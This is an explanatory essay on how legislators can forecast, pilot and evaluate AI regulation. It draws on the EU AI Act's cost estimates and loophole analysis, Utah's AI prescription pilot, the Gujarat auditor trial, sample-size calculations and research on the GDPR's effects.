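Analysts can find the most important arrow by calculating how much the result would improve if each one worked perfectly. In that experiment, people failed to reject 17.9% of false stories with unlabelled AI images, and labels cut this by 2.8 percentage points. If platforms label only 33% of deepfakes, the average cut is about 0.9 points (0.33 × 2.8). Labelling all deepfakes would raise the cut to 2.8 points. If platforms still labelled only 33% but every viewer who saw a label rejected the story, the cut would be 5.9 points (0.33 × 17.9).

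Neither improvement is realistic, but viewers' reactions could change the result more than better detection could. They could also reverse the result, because viewers may trust unlabelled images more. The legislature should therefore test the label on viewers before it makes platforms pay for better detection.

The last step matters because people reinterpret results afterwards. Supporters can blame weak enforcement if the rule disappoints, and opponents can credit something else if false beliefs decline. These claims are harder to make if both sides have agreed in advance that a gain of less than one point means the label doesn't work.

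### Reading a draft as an adversary

In computer security, a "red team" attacks a system to find its weaknesses before real attackers do. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, applied this method to the EU's AI Act, looking for ways companies could benefit from avoision, which is conduct on the border between legal avoidance and illegal evasion. They sorted the tactics by whether a company tries to fall outside the law's scope, qualify for an exemption or be placed in a category with lighter requirements.

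A company could try to leave the law's scope by having an employee approve each output. The Act defines an AI system partly by its autonomy, so the company might argue that the software only gives advice. It could also put that employee outside the EU and argue that Europeans receive a human decision. The risk would hardly change, since people often follow bad advice from software.

When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar crops that the rules didn't cover. Breeders had already used radiation for decades, so the rules may only have made an old method more attractive. To prevent similar avoidance of AI rules, Yew and colleagues recommend that legislators state that adding a person or conventional software doesn't take an AI system out of scope.

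Companies could also avoid the rules by claiming exemptions. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems built solely for scientific research, so a company could classify commercial work as research and then use the results in its products. Japan used a research exemption in the international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year. The Act also exempts some open-source models, and a company could claim this exemption while withholding parts that others need to use the model. Yew and colleagues recommend technical standards that add conditions to the exemptions, such as what a company must release to count as open source.

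A company that can't avoid the EU AI Act may still be able to choose a category with fewer requirements. AI that assesses students is high-risk, but a company could market the same product as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in schools. Yew and colleagues think this may already be happening. In the United States, Chrysler similarly designed a small 2001 car to count as a light truck, which had to meet less demanding environmental requirements.

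Their remedy for miscategorised products is to have independent assessors check the risk instead of letting companies grade their own products. EU legislators have done little to make companies' own ratings easier to check. Under recent amendments, a company that decides its system isn't high-risk still has to register it, but the database will no longer give the company's reason, according to *AI Omnibus*, an analysis by the civil-society group ECNL. The Commission had wanted to drop this registration requirement.

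Yew and colleagues say that most of their AI examples are hypotheses, because the law is new and companies are still working out how to respond. Courts may also reject some of the tactics. Google argued that an Illinois privacy law didn't apply to it because it did the relevant work on remote servers, and a judge refused to dismiss the case. The AI Act's drafters anticipated some of these tactics, since a recital extends the law to foreign companies whose output is intended for use in the EU.

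A red team's list gives legislators possibilities to check, but it doesn't show how many companies will use each loophole. Closing a loophole also has drawbacks. A definition broad enough to cover every tactic could also cover ordinary software, and Yew and colleagues accept that loopholes sometimes lead to useful inventions.

### What the Commission assumed about the AI Act

Many governments require officials to write a regulatory impact assessment before they propose a major rule. Officials describe the problem, compare several options and estimate the costs and benefits of each. In the EU, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviews the Commission's assessments.

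The board rejected the first impact assessment for the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021). Among other things, it wanted officials to explain the scale of the costs for regulated products and to "make clear what success would look like". It approved a revised version in March 2021 but complained that officials had still not justified the cost figures or given their sources. The summary of benefits described the reduction in risks to safety and fundamental rights as "not quantifiable".

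The Regulatory Scrutiny Board can give a favourable opinion to an assessment whose predictions are wrong, and a proposal can sometimes proceed despite a negative opinion. The board's second opinion on the assessment for the Cloud and AI Development Act was negative, but the board then let officials proceed with a text they submitted in April 2026 (European Commission, *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion*, 2026).

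In the AI Act's assessment, the Commission made several assumptions about how people would respond. It expected that:

- careful companies already tested their systems for accuracy, so that duty would cost them nothing extra;
- companies would learn to comply more cheaply;
- customers would trust regulated AI more and buy more of it;
- developers would have no reason to move abroad, because foreign companies selling in the EU would face the same rules;
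- some investors might prefer AI that the rules didn't cover.

The assumption about trust has the least support. Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the proposal, told Tech Monitor there was no evidence that lack of trust was holding back European AI start-ups. The assumption about location follows from the law's design, but it covers only products for the European market.

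The cost method also assumes full compliance. It adds up the cost of each task the law requires, so it can't predict how many companies will ignore the law or redesign products to avoid it.

### Where the 17% and the €400,000 came from

The Commission took its cost data from a study it had commissioned. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, considered a hypothetical average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. They listed the work that each of five requirements would involve and estimated the cost of the time it would take.

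| Requirement | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The study's total of 17% of €170,000 applies to a high-risk system whose developer did none of the compliance work before the law. The Commission's assessment left out robustness and accuracy as normal business practice, and human oversight as a cost for the system's user. That left €10,780, which the Commission cut by about a third for other work that companies would do anyway, to €6,000 to €7,000 per system, or about 4% of the €170,000. For this reason, Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act*, warned readers to treat the study and the assessment as separate sources.

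DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* described the 17% as a share of total AI investment. Mueller, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, forecast that the law would also cut AI investment by almost 20%. The €31 billion is 17% of about €182 billion, the sum of the highest estimates of EU AI investment that the Commission used for 2021 to 2025.

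CEPS, the think tank that led the study, pointed out in its reply, *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), that the main duties apply only to high-risk systems. The study had assumed these were 10% of the total, which would reduce Mueller's figure to about €3 billion. Subtracting the cost of work that companies would do anyway brings it to about €2 billion.

Mueller replied that the 10% was arbitrary and that the high-risk sectors make up 35% of the economy. He was right that nobody knew the true share, but a 35% share would still give only €11 billion. And the law covers just some uses within those sectors. In education, it covers software that grades students but not software that schedules classes.

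Mueller also forecast that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS thinks he added the study's estimate of up to €330,000 to set up a quality management system (a company's documented procedures for checking its products) to its estimate of €71,400 a year to maintain one. A Commission official told Tech Monitor instead that the number was one expert's maximum, based on medical devices. Either way, the figure applies to a company that starts with no such system, and the company could spread most of the cost over several products.

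Yew and colleagues repeat both figures, as upper limits, to explain why companies would look for loopholes. Most companies probably have a weaker motive than they would at those limits.

The study may also have underestimated costs. Renda and colleagues did not include the cost of outside lawyers and consultants, and they warned that qualified certifiers were so scarce that early assessments might cost much more. The European Commission had counted on technical standards to make compliance cheaper. In 2025 it warned that missing standards and delays in appointing authorities could significantly raise costs, and it proposed postponing the high-risk rules.

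The high-risk duties now start in December 2027, a delay neither side predicted. They therefore can't have cost Europe €31 billion by 2025, as one side forecast, or increased trust by then, as the other forecast.

### How accurate cost forecasts have been

Environmental and workplace safety rules have a longer record. In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) compared regulators' advance estimates of cost with later measurements for 25 rules, mostly American. They counted an estimate as accurate if the actual cost was within 25% of it or inside its stated range.

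| | Too high | Accurate | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Cost per unit of pollution reduced | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Amount of pollution reduced | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

Regulators overestimated total costs six times as often as they underestimated them, partly because companies found cheaper ways to comply. Forecasters expected the equipment that removes sulphur dioxide from power-station smoke to catch 80 to 85% of it, and it caught about 95%. Industry had put the cost of cutting sulphur dioxide at up to $1,500 a ton, but by the late 1990s a permit to emit a ton cost about $150.

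The other main reason some rules cost less than predicted is that they achieved less. Companies spent far less than expected on a 1976 rule for coke ovens, mainly because many didn't fully comply. An official who saw only the spending might conclude that the rule was a bargain. Federal environmental and workplace agencies underestimated the cost per unit about as often as they overestimated it. The clearest overestimates were for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, where regulators' estimates were too high in seven of eight cases.

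Industry's protests can also make its own cost forecast wrong. If companies win a delay, they have time to find cheaper methods, so complying costs less than it would have under the original deadline. Harrington and colleagues think this happened with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

Regulators also misjudge benefits. According to the Cato Institute's *Presume Much*, the research group Resources for the Future found that regulators overestimated benefits by 25% or more in 10 of 22 cases, underestimated them in six and were roughly right in six. A legislator who discounts industry's cost estimates should therefore also question the government's benefit estimates.

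This record is only a rough guide to AI. Complying with AI rules mostly takes staff time, so cheaper equipment, such as a filter, won't lower the cost, though companies can use AI to draft documents and run tests. Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022) suggests letting companies choose how to comply and considering an escape clause in case costs are much higher than expected. Both lessons should carry over to AI, although an escape clause gives companies a reason to report high costs.

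### Threats to leave and warnings of lost innovation

In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, which was still under negotiation. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave, and it later signed the EU's code of practice. Companies have more often held back individual products. In 2024 Meta kept an image-processing model out of the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation, and Apple delayed its AI features there because of a competition law.

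In August 2023, Meta carried out a threat in Canada and began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram to avoid paying publishers. News earned Meta little money, and a threat to drop something is more believable when the company would lose little by doing so.

Legislators can estimate whether a company would leave the EU over a new AI rule by comparing the profit it would lose with the cost of complying. Suppose a company earns €10 billion a year, a fifth of it in the EU, with a 30% profit margin. Leaving would cost it €600 million a year. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) put the cost of complying with a draft of the rules for general-purpose models at 0.07% to 1.34% of the cost of building one. For a €1 billion model, that is at most about €13 million. The maximum fine of 3% of turnover, €300 million, would also cost less than leaving. On these figures, the company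 would have a reason to leave only if the law prohibited something it couldn't change.

A small company might choose differently. Suppose a start-up expects to earn €150,000 a year from a high-risk product in the EU and has no quality management system. After paying to maintain one, it would keep €78,600 a year, so it would need between two and a half and just over four years to recover the set-up cost. It might never enter the market, and nobody would record that as a departure.

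Opponents of California's SB 1047 warned that it would drive AI companies out of the state, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, so their forecast was never tested. No leading developer appears to have left because of SB 53, but that law is weaker, so this doesn't refute the forecast.

Warnings of lost innovation are harder to check, because they concern products that nobody made. Some rest on loose comparisons, such as Liza's use of India's Licence Raj, the permit system that restricted business until 1991, to suggest that strict AI rules could slow growth. Indian companies needed permission to set up and run a business, whereas most AI systems face no high-risk duties under the AI Act. A better forecast would specify the kind of product at risk, the expected fall in investment in it, and a comparison group chosen in advance. The same applies to the Commission's forecast that regulation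 would increase demand.

The Commission also counted costs differently for different laws. According to Voss (2022), a critique by a centre-right member of the European Parliament, when the Commission assessed the GDPR it estimated what companies would save by following one set of rules instead of many, but not what compliance would cost them.

### Forecasters and simulated people

Asking experts for forecasts costs little, but they have a mixed record of predicting how people will behave. When researchers tested 54 programmes to get 61,000 American gym members to exercise more, outside forecasters, including specialists, couldn't predict which would work best. A legislature that relies on expert forecasts should at least record them as numbers, so it can learn whose predictions to trust.

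Simulated people have done better on a narrower task, predicting how Americans would respond in survey experiments. GPT-4's predictions for 70 such experiments correlated strongly with the real effects (about 0.85), though they exaggerated the size of those effects. This could help officials choose which wordings of a label to test on real people. But the experiments measured what people answered just after reading something, while a rule's effect depends on what they do for months afterwards. Companies are harder to simulate because they can hire lawyers, lobby or change their products. Nobody appears to have compared a simulation of how companies would respond to an AI rule with what they did once the rule applied.

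## Trying a rule on a small scale first

A government that can't predict how companies will respond to a rule can apply it to a few of them and see what they do. But officials call several kinds of exercises "pilots," and not all of them test a rule.

In a regulatory sandbox, firms try out products under supervision while the government relaxes or adapts the rules for a limited time. In a trial, the government imposes a new duty on some firms or places, ideally chosen at random, and compares them with the rest. In a staged rollout, the duty eventually applies to everyone but starts earlier for some, and those still waiting serve as the comparison group.

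A regulatory sandbox mainly tests the product. Trials and staged rollouts can test whether a rule has the effects regulators expect, because the firms not yet covered provide an estimate of what would have happened without it. This works only if someone measures the same outcome in both groups. The EU's AI Act came into force in phases, but each duty mostly starts on the same day for every company it covers, which leaves no comparison group inside the EU.

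### The AI sandboxes

Article 57 of the AI Act requires every EU country to have at least one AI sandbox. This year's amendments moved the deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). In August 2025 only Spain had a sandbox running, and sixteen countries had announced no plans for one, according to European Parliament research cited in Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026). Spain's sandbox has hosted 12 high-risk systems. Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring start in December 2027, so a country that opens its sandbox on the deadline will give companies about four months to experiment before they have to comply.

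The schemes differ in what they offer companies and in what the public gets to see.

| Scheme | What companies get | What officials collect | What they publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act sandboxes | Guidance, and no fines if they follow it in good faith | A report on each project | Yearly reports or summaries; project reports only if the company agrees |
| Utah's AI sandbox | An agreement adjusting a specific rule for one to three years | Depends on the agreement; monthly data in the best-known pilot | Agreements and summaries of the data |
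| Texas's sandbox, under a 2025 state AI law | Up to 36 months of testing without certain licences | Quarterly reports on performance, risks and user feedback | A yearly report to the legislature |
| AI Airlock, run by the UK's medicines regulator | Help in working out what evidence an AI medical device needs | Findings from tests of each device | Reports on the programme |

In October 2025, the British government also proposed "AI Growth Labs", which would relax particular rules for a limited time. None of the schemes in the table appears to require a comparison group.

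Utah's best-known pilot lets a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs. In the first phase, a physician has to authorise every renewal. Later, physicians will check only a sample. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one looked at the case, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

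Doctronic's own physicians supplied these figures, though the state has started an independent review. The 97% approval rate is also biased upward, because second physicians looked only at renewals that the first had questioned, so their opinions could raise the rate but not lower it. The figures also don't show how often two doctors disagree about a renewal that a person handled. Three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but also no "robust evidence on benefits", because the office had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

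The pilot could also have tested a rule. The signed contract, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026), requires the company to tell users they are dealing with an AI before discussing their prescription. Because every user gets the notice, nobody can learn what effect it has. Randomly giving each user one of two versions would have cost almost nothing.

Utah has since started to write permanent rules, and on 24 November it posted a draft law on clinical AI for its 2027 session. Under the draft, a review is meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it (Nonalgorithmic, 2026, *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement*). The pilot's published figures don't cover whether physicians who review this way catch the AI's mistakes, but the state could test this by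 adding some wrong renewals to their queue. Utah may get better evidence from the three health pilots it approved in October (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*), because these come with outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

### What the British financial sandbox showed

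The best evidence on sandboxes comes from finance. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) created the first one in 2015 and had admitted 118 firms in five rounds by 2019. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) treats these rounds as a staged rollout. It compares firms already in the sandbox with firms that would enter later, and then with similar firms that never entered. In both comparisons, firms that entered raised about 15% more capital, or roughly $700,000. Their chance of raising any money rose by 50%. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), adds that more of them survived and they patented more.

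The sandbox seems to have helped by reassuring investors and by guiding firms through the regulations. Small and young firms gained most. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less, presumably because they needed less guidance.

This is good evidence that admission helps firms, but not that any financial rule works. The study measured investment, and according to the paper it was too early to judge effects on consumers or financial stability. The FCA also chose firms that it thought offered a genuine innovation, so admission was a sign of quality. If every firm could enter, investors would learn nothing from admission, and part of the 15% would probably disappear.

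### Honest auditors in Gujarat

A real trial of a regulatory duty took place in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, industrial plants there that could pollute heavily have had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state's pollution regulator. Everyone involved thought the reports were worthless. An audit often cost less than the laboratory tests it was supposed to include, so some auditors were probably making up their readings.

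Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The test covered all 473 plants in two regions that were subject to the audit rule. A lottery put 233 of them under the new system for two years, and the other 240 stayed under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
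| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | A lottery |
| Who pays | The plant, about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees ($900) on average |
| Checks | Very few | Another team repeats 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on accuracy |

The researchers also sent the checking teams to some plants under the old system, so they could compare the auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups. For soot and dust, auditors under the old system reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, while the checking teams found 59%. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the old system's readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the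 plants the lottery had assigned them.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the plants that cleaned up were the worst polluters. The regulator usually let small violations pass but often cut off the electricity of a plant that polluted at ten times the limit, so only the worst polluters had much to fear from an honest report.

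The estimate of the fall in pollution depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though the researchers have reason to think those readings were genuine. They tested the reforms together, so they can't say how much each one contributed, but reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. They put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and, much more tentatively, the benefit at $7,300.

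The trial tested each step of the causal model. Changing how auditors got work and pay led to honest reports, and honest reports led to less pollution. If the researchers had measured only pollution and found no change, they couldn't have told whether the auditors had kept lying or the plants had ignored honest reports.

### The same trial for AI auditors

Companies also choose and pay their auditors under New York City's bias-audit law and Illinois's law on frontier developers. New York City's law is better suited to a trial because it could apply to hundreds of employers.

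1. The city lists the employers that use covered hiring tools and splits the list by lot.
2. Half the employers keep choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other half, the city draws an auditor by lot and pays a flat fee from a common fund.
3. A second auditor recalculates a random fifth of the impact ratios in both groups from the employers' raw data.
4. In the second year, the assigned auditors whose figures match the second auditor's earn more.
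5. At the end, the city measures the ratios at every employer in both groups, including those that published nothing.

The hardest part of a trial in New York City would be listing the employers the law covers, since employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies. The Gujarat experiment had a milder version of this problem. It started with 633 plants but dropped 160 because the audit rule turned out not to cover them. The city would also have to tell auditors exactly how to calculate the impact ratio, because its current rules leave enough to their judgment that two honest auditors could disagree. And since many employers buy the same software, the lottery should assign vendors rather than individual employers to each group. Otherwise a vendor that fixed its tool for employers in one group would also fix it for those in the other.

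I expect a small trial in New York City would make bias audits more honest but do much less to improve the hiring tools. Gujarat's regulator could close a polluting plant, whereas New York City's law sets no limit on bias, so an honest audit exposes an employer mainly to lawsuits. If so, the trial would show that the law lacks a penalty for biased tools.

Illinois can't run this trial because there are too few frontier developers to form two groups. It could have a second auditor repeat a random share of each audit. That would test the auditors' accuracy, but not whether audits make AI models safer.

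### How many cases a trial needs

Suppose 2% of the decisions an AI product makes lead to a complaint, and legislators hope that a rule will halve the rate. By chance alone, a small trial could easily show no difference, or a difference in the wrong direction. Researchers usually choose a size that gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of finding an effect when there is none. The number of cases needed in each group is then about

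*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates without and with the rule, and 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which comes from the 5% and the 80%. For a fall from 2% to 1%,

*n* = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

Decisions made by one company's product tend to go wrong together, so each extra case from the same company adds less information than an independent case would. With *m* cases from each company and a correlation of *ρ* between them, the trial needs 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times as many cases as it would if they were all independent. With 50 cases per company and a correlation of 0.05, that is 3.45 times as many, so a trial that would need about 2,300 independent cases in each group needs nearly 8,000 cases from 160 companies in each group.

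Large changes in common behaviour are much easier to detect. By the same formula, detecting the fall in false readings in Gujarat, from 29% to about 5%, would take only about 35 independent readings per group. Detecting a fall in a rare harm from 0.02% to 0.01% would take about 235,000 cases per group.

A pilot with no incidents can still miss a risk that would cause many incidents at a larger scale. If the true rate of incidents is 0.1%, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 uses is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A pilot of 3,000 uses with no incidents is therefore still consistent with a rate of 0.1%, which would mean about a thousand incidents in a million uses. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible rate after a pilot with no incidents is 3 divided by the number of uses.

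Utah planned for physicians to review the AI's output for the first 250 patients, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Even if the AI made no serious mistakes with them, a true rate of 1.2% would still be plausible. Checking only a sample makes serious mistakes harder to find. If 3 of 3,000 renewals are dangerous and physicians check a random 10%, they have a 73% chance of seeing none of the three.

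A pilot is too small to measure the risk of a catastrophe. Five frontier developers in a three-year pilot provide 15 company-years of data. If none of them causes a catastrophe, the risk could still be as high as 18% per company per year. A pilot can test whether a safety rule changes what developers do, such as whether they run the tests they promised or report a break-in within the deadline. Other evidence is needed to judge whether that conduct prevents catastrophes.

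### Why pilots mislead

Even a large pilot can give the wrong answer about what a permanent rule would do.

Companies apply to join a sandbox, and officials choose among them. Doctronic, for example, approached Utah. A company that cuts corners has little reason to invite a regulator in, so a rule that works well on volunteers may work much less well on the companies that made legislators want it. The Gujarat trial avoided this problem by including every eligible plant in the two regions, whether or not its owner was willing.

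Companies may behave better during a pilot because they know they are being watched. Auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could turn on its pollution filters for the day. Similarly, AI companies in a pilot know which months will be measured and can assign their best staff to the product until the pilot ends. Unannounced checks help, and so does measuring again afterwards.

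**Spillover between firms.** Comparing firms with and without a rule assumes that the rule doesn't affect the firms without it. In Gujarat, after a recent surprise check at a plant they audited under the old system, auditors reported more honestly at other old-system plants, probably because they realised that someone might check those too. Spillover like this makes a rule look weaker than it is. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, found that the British sandbox also benefited firms outside it. If risky customers move to firms without the rule, the rule instead looks better than it is, because the comparison group has become more dangerous.

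A small, temporary trial can miss responses that appear only when a rule is widespread or long-lasting. A company is unlikely to redesign its product or move abroad to escape a duty that lasts two years and applies to half its rivals, but it may do so once the duty is permanent. A rule covering a whole country might also run out of good auditors, even though more auditors wanted to join the Gujarat trial than it could use, partly because it paid well. The researchers warn that, over a longer period, the teams checking the auditors might begin to collude with them.

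A temporary rule can also look less effective than a permanent one. A company may not pay for monitoring software that it would need for only two years, and an auditor has less reason to protect its reputation in a scheme that is about to end.

A staged rollout avoids some of these problems because everyone knows the rule will be permanent. A legislature could apply a new duty to a random third of the covered companies each year and compare those that have it with those still waiting. Companies that go first will complain that their rivals have lower costs in the meantime, and those still waiting may start to comply early, which shrinks the difference between the groups. Regulators can avoid the complaint by giving every company the same duty and randomising only enforcement. New York City's consumer department, for example, could choose employers to inspect at random and then see whether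 they publish more audits than the others. Under the State Comptroller's reading of the department's powers, this would need no new law, and it would reach employers that nobody has complained about.

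## Reviewing a rule after it takes effect

Most AI rules start on the same day for every company they cover, with no trial. A government can still measure such a rule's effects if it has data from before the rule began and a comparison group that the rule doesn't affect.

### Difference in differences

Economists usually estimate a rule's effect with a method called difference in differences. They measure how much an outcome changed where the rule applies, then subtract the change over the same period somewhere it doesn't. Suppose one state requires banks to let a person reconsider loan applications that software has refused, and a neighbouring state doesn't. Both states count wrongful refusals per 10,000 applications. The estimated effect is the change in the first state's rate minus the change in the second's.

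| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with the rule | 50 | 45 | −5 |
| Neighbouring state | 40 | 44 | +4 |

The estimated effect is

(45 − 50) − (44 − 40) = −9

Judging by the neighbour's figures, wrongful refusals would probably have risen to 54 per 10,000 applications without the rule, so it prevented about 9 per 10,000. An official who looked only at the first state would put the effect at 5. One who had only the second year's figures would compare 45 in the first state with 44 in its neighbour and conclude that the rule had no effect.

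Officials have to collect figures early, because nobody can reconstruct the first year's figures once banks have deleted their records or replaced the software. Companies also start preparing when a law passes, so figures from the month before it applies may already include part of its effect.

The method assumes that both states would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Evaluators can partly test this by checking whether the two states' rates of wrongful refusal moved together in earlier years. Spillover can also distort the result, as it can in a trial. If banks moved their worst software to the neighbouring state, and this caused three of its four extra refusals, its refusals would have risen by only one without the rule. The rule then prevented 6 wrongful refusals per 10,000 applications in the first state, not 9, and caused three in the second.

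### Clustering below a threshold

If a rule applies only above a certain size, evaluators can look for companies that stopped just short of it. Several French labour laws start to apply at 50 employees, and economists have found unusually many French firms with slightly fewer.

Suppose five successive size bands contain 20, 18, 25, 5 and 12 companies, and the rule's threshold lies between the third and fourth bands. A smooth decline would give 20, 18, 16, 14 and 12. The band just below the threshold has nine more companies than this, and the band just above it has nine fewer, so about nine companies probably stayed small or understated their size.

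Checking whether models cluster just below a regulatory threshold requires no comparison group, but it shows only that companies reacted, not whether the rule made anyone safer. It also requires accurate figures for training compute, and Epoch AI's estimates are too rough to reveal a cluster below the EU's threshold. The European Commission could do better, because developers of most general-purpose models must document their training compute and provide the documents on request.

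### What researchers learned from the GDPR

The GDPR, the EU's privacy law, is a good example for AI legislators because economists have studied its effects on companies closely. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and applied it from May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. The starting date didn't change, so researchers could collect data from before and after it.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside vendors that more than 27,000 top websites used for jobs such as advertising and measuring traffic. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites cut their use of vendors by 15% for EU residents. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. Economists measure concentration by adding up the squares of firms' market shares. If four vendors had shares of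 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, a shift to about 47%, 32%, 16% and 5% would raise concentration by 17%.

Many supporters hoped that the GDPR would weaken the largest data companies, but at first it strengthened them. By the end of 2018, total vendor use and concentration had returned to about their old levels, except in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely. A review in December would therefore have found little of the large effect that was visible in June. Websites may have become less careful about complying when the heavy fines didn't arrive, in which case the rebound shows weak enforcement rather than a weak rule.

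Effects on investment are harder to interpret. In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021), Jia, Jin and Wagman used difference in differences to compare financing deals for young technology companies in the EU with deals in the United States and the rest of the world. EU companies did worse after the law took effect in May 2018, in both the number of deals and the money raised. The effect after the law's adoption in 2016 was much smaller.

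Critics of GDPR had forecast a fall in investment, and they reported it as a collapse. *Venture capital invested in EU technology firms has fallen* (2018), from the Washington think tank ITIF, cited an early version of the study and reported that the money invested had fallen by more than 50% and the number of deals by 18%. These figures compared Europe with the United States rather than measuring a drop in Europe alone. AdExchanger's *Academic study shows European startup investments diminished in the wake of GDPR* later gave the gap as 36%. MediaPost's *GDPR Chill* reported that investment within the EU had fallen by 36%, then noted that the EU had been flat while other regions gained 50% from 2017 to 2018.

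Those two statements can both be true. If Europe stays at 100 deals a month while the rest of the world goes from 100 to 150, Europe has a third fewer deals than if it had kept pace, even though its own number has not fallen. That is a loss if Europe would otherwise have shared in the boom. If the boom had purely American causes, the loss is smaller or zero.

The American explanation is less likely because the gap was widest for new companies, companies that rely on data and companies that sell to consumers, which the GDPR should affect most. However, the researchers warned that investors might be waiting to see how the law worked, or might have moved their money to American companies, according to MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding*. Money that moved would count twice, as a European loss and an American gain. A follow-up by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), *How Does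 Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, found that fewer American investors led European funding rounds or financed them alone after the GDPR, which is consistent with part of that warning.

The largest estimates come from app stores. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They attributed the disappearance of about a third of the available apps to the GDPR, and found that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. They then modeled how users choose apps and how developers decide whether to launch them, to compare the long-run market with and without the law. In the model, the GDPR cut both app use and consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay, by about a third.

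In a 2022 reply from the University of Oxford, Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns objected that the study had no control condition and left out a key variable, so it probably overestimated how many apps the GDPR removed. The objection is serious because a before-and-after comparison can't separate the GDPR's effects from those of other changes in 2018. Google was tightening its own requirements that year, for example by making new apps support a recent version of Android. But a control group would be hard to find, since the Play Store is worldwide and a developer anywhere may have European users.

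None of these studies measured what privacy is worth to people. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* reports that apps became less intrusive, which was one of the law's aims. Suppose users got 100 units of value from apps before the law and 67 after. They would break even if better privacy made the remaining apps worth about 50% more to them. Nobody knows whether it did. Janßen and colleagues say only that the privacy benefits, whatever they are, came at a substantial cost.

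On this evidence, the critics were broadly right that the GDPR would make it harder for young European technology companies to raise money, at least in the first year. The law's drafters expected more privacy to build trust and help the digital economy grow. The app study is evidence against that expectation, but its design is disputed.

### Governments' own reviews

Academics chose to do these studies, and no government had to act on them. Some governments require officials to carry out a post-implementation review, a planned evaluation of whether a rule worked as expected.

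Since 2015, British ministers who regulate business through secondary legislation (detailed rules made under an Act of Parliament) have generally had to include a duty to review the rules within five years or explain why a review isn't appropriate. This duty doesn't apply to Acts themselves. The Regulatory Policy Committee, the official watchdog for this work, has repeatedly complained that departments don't complete many of the reviews that are due.

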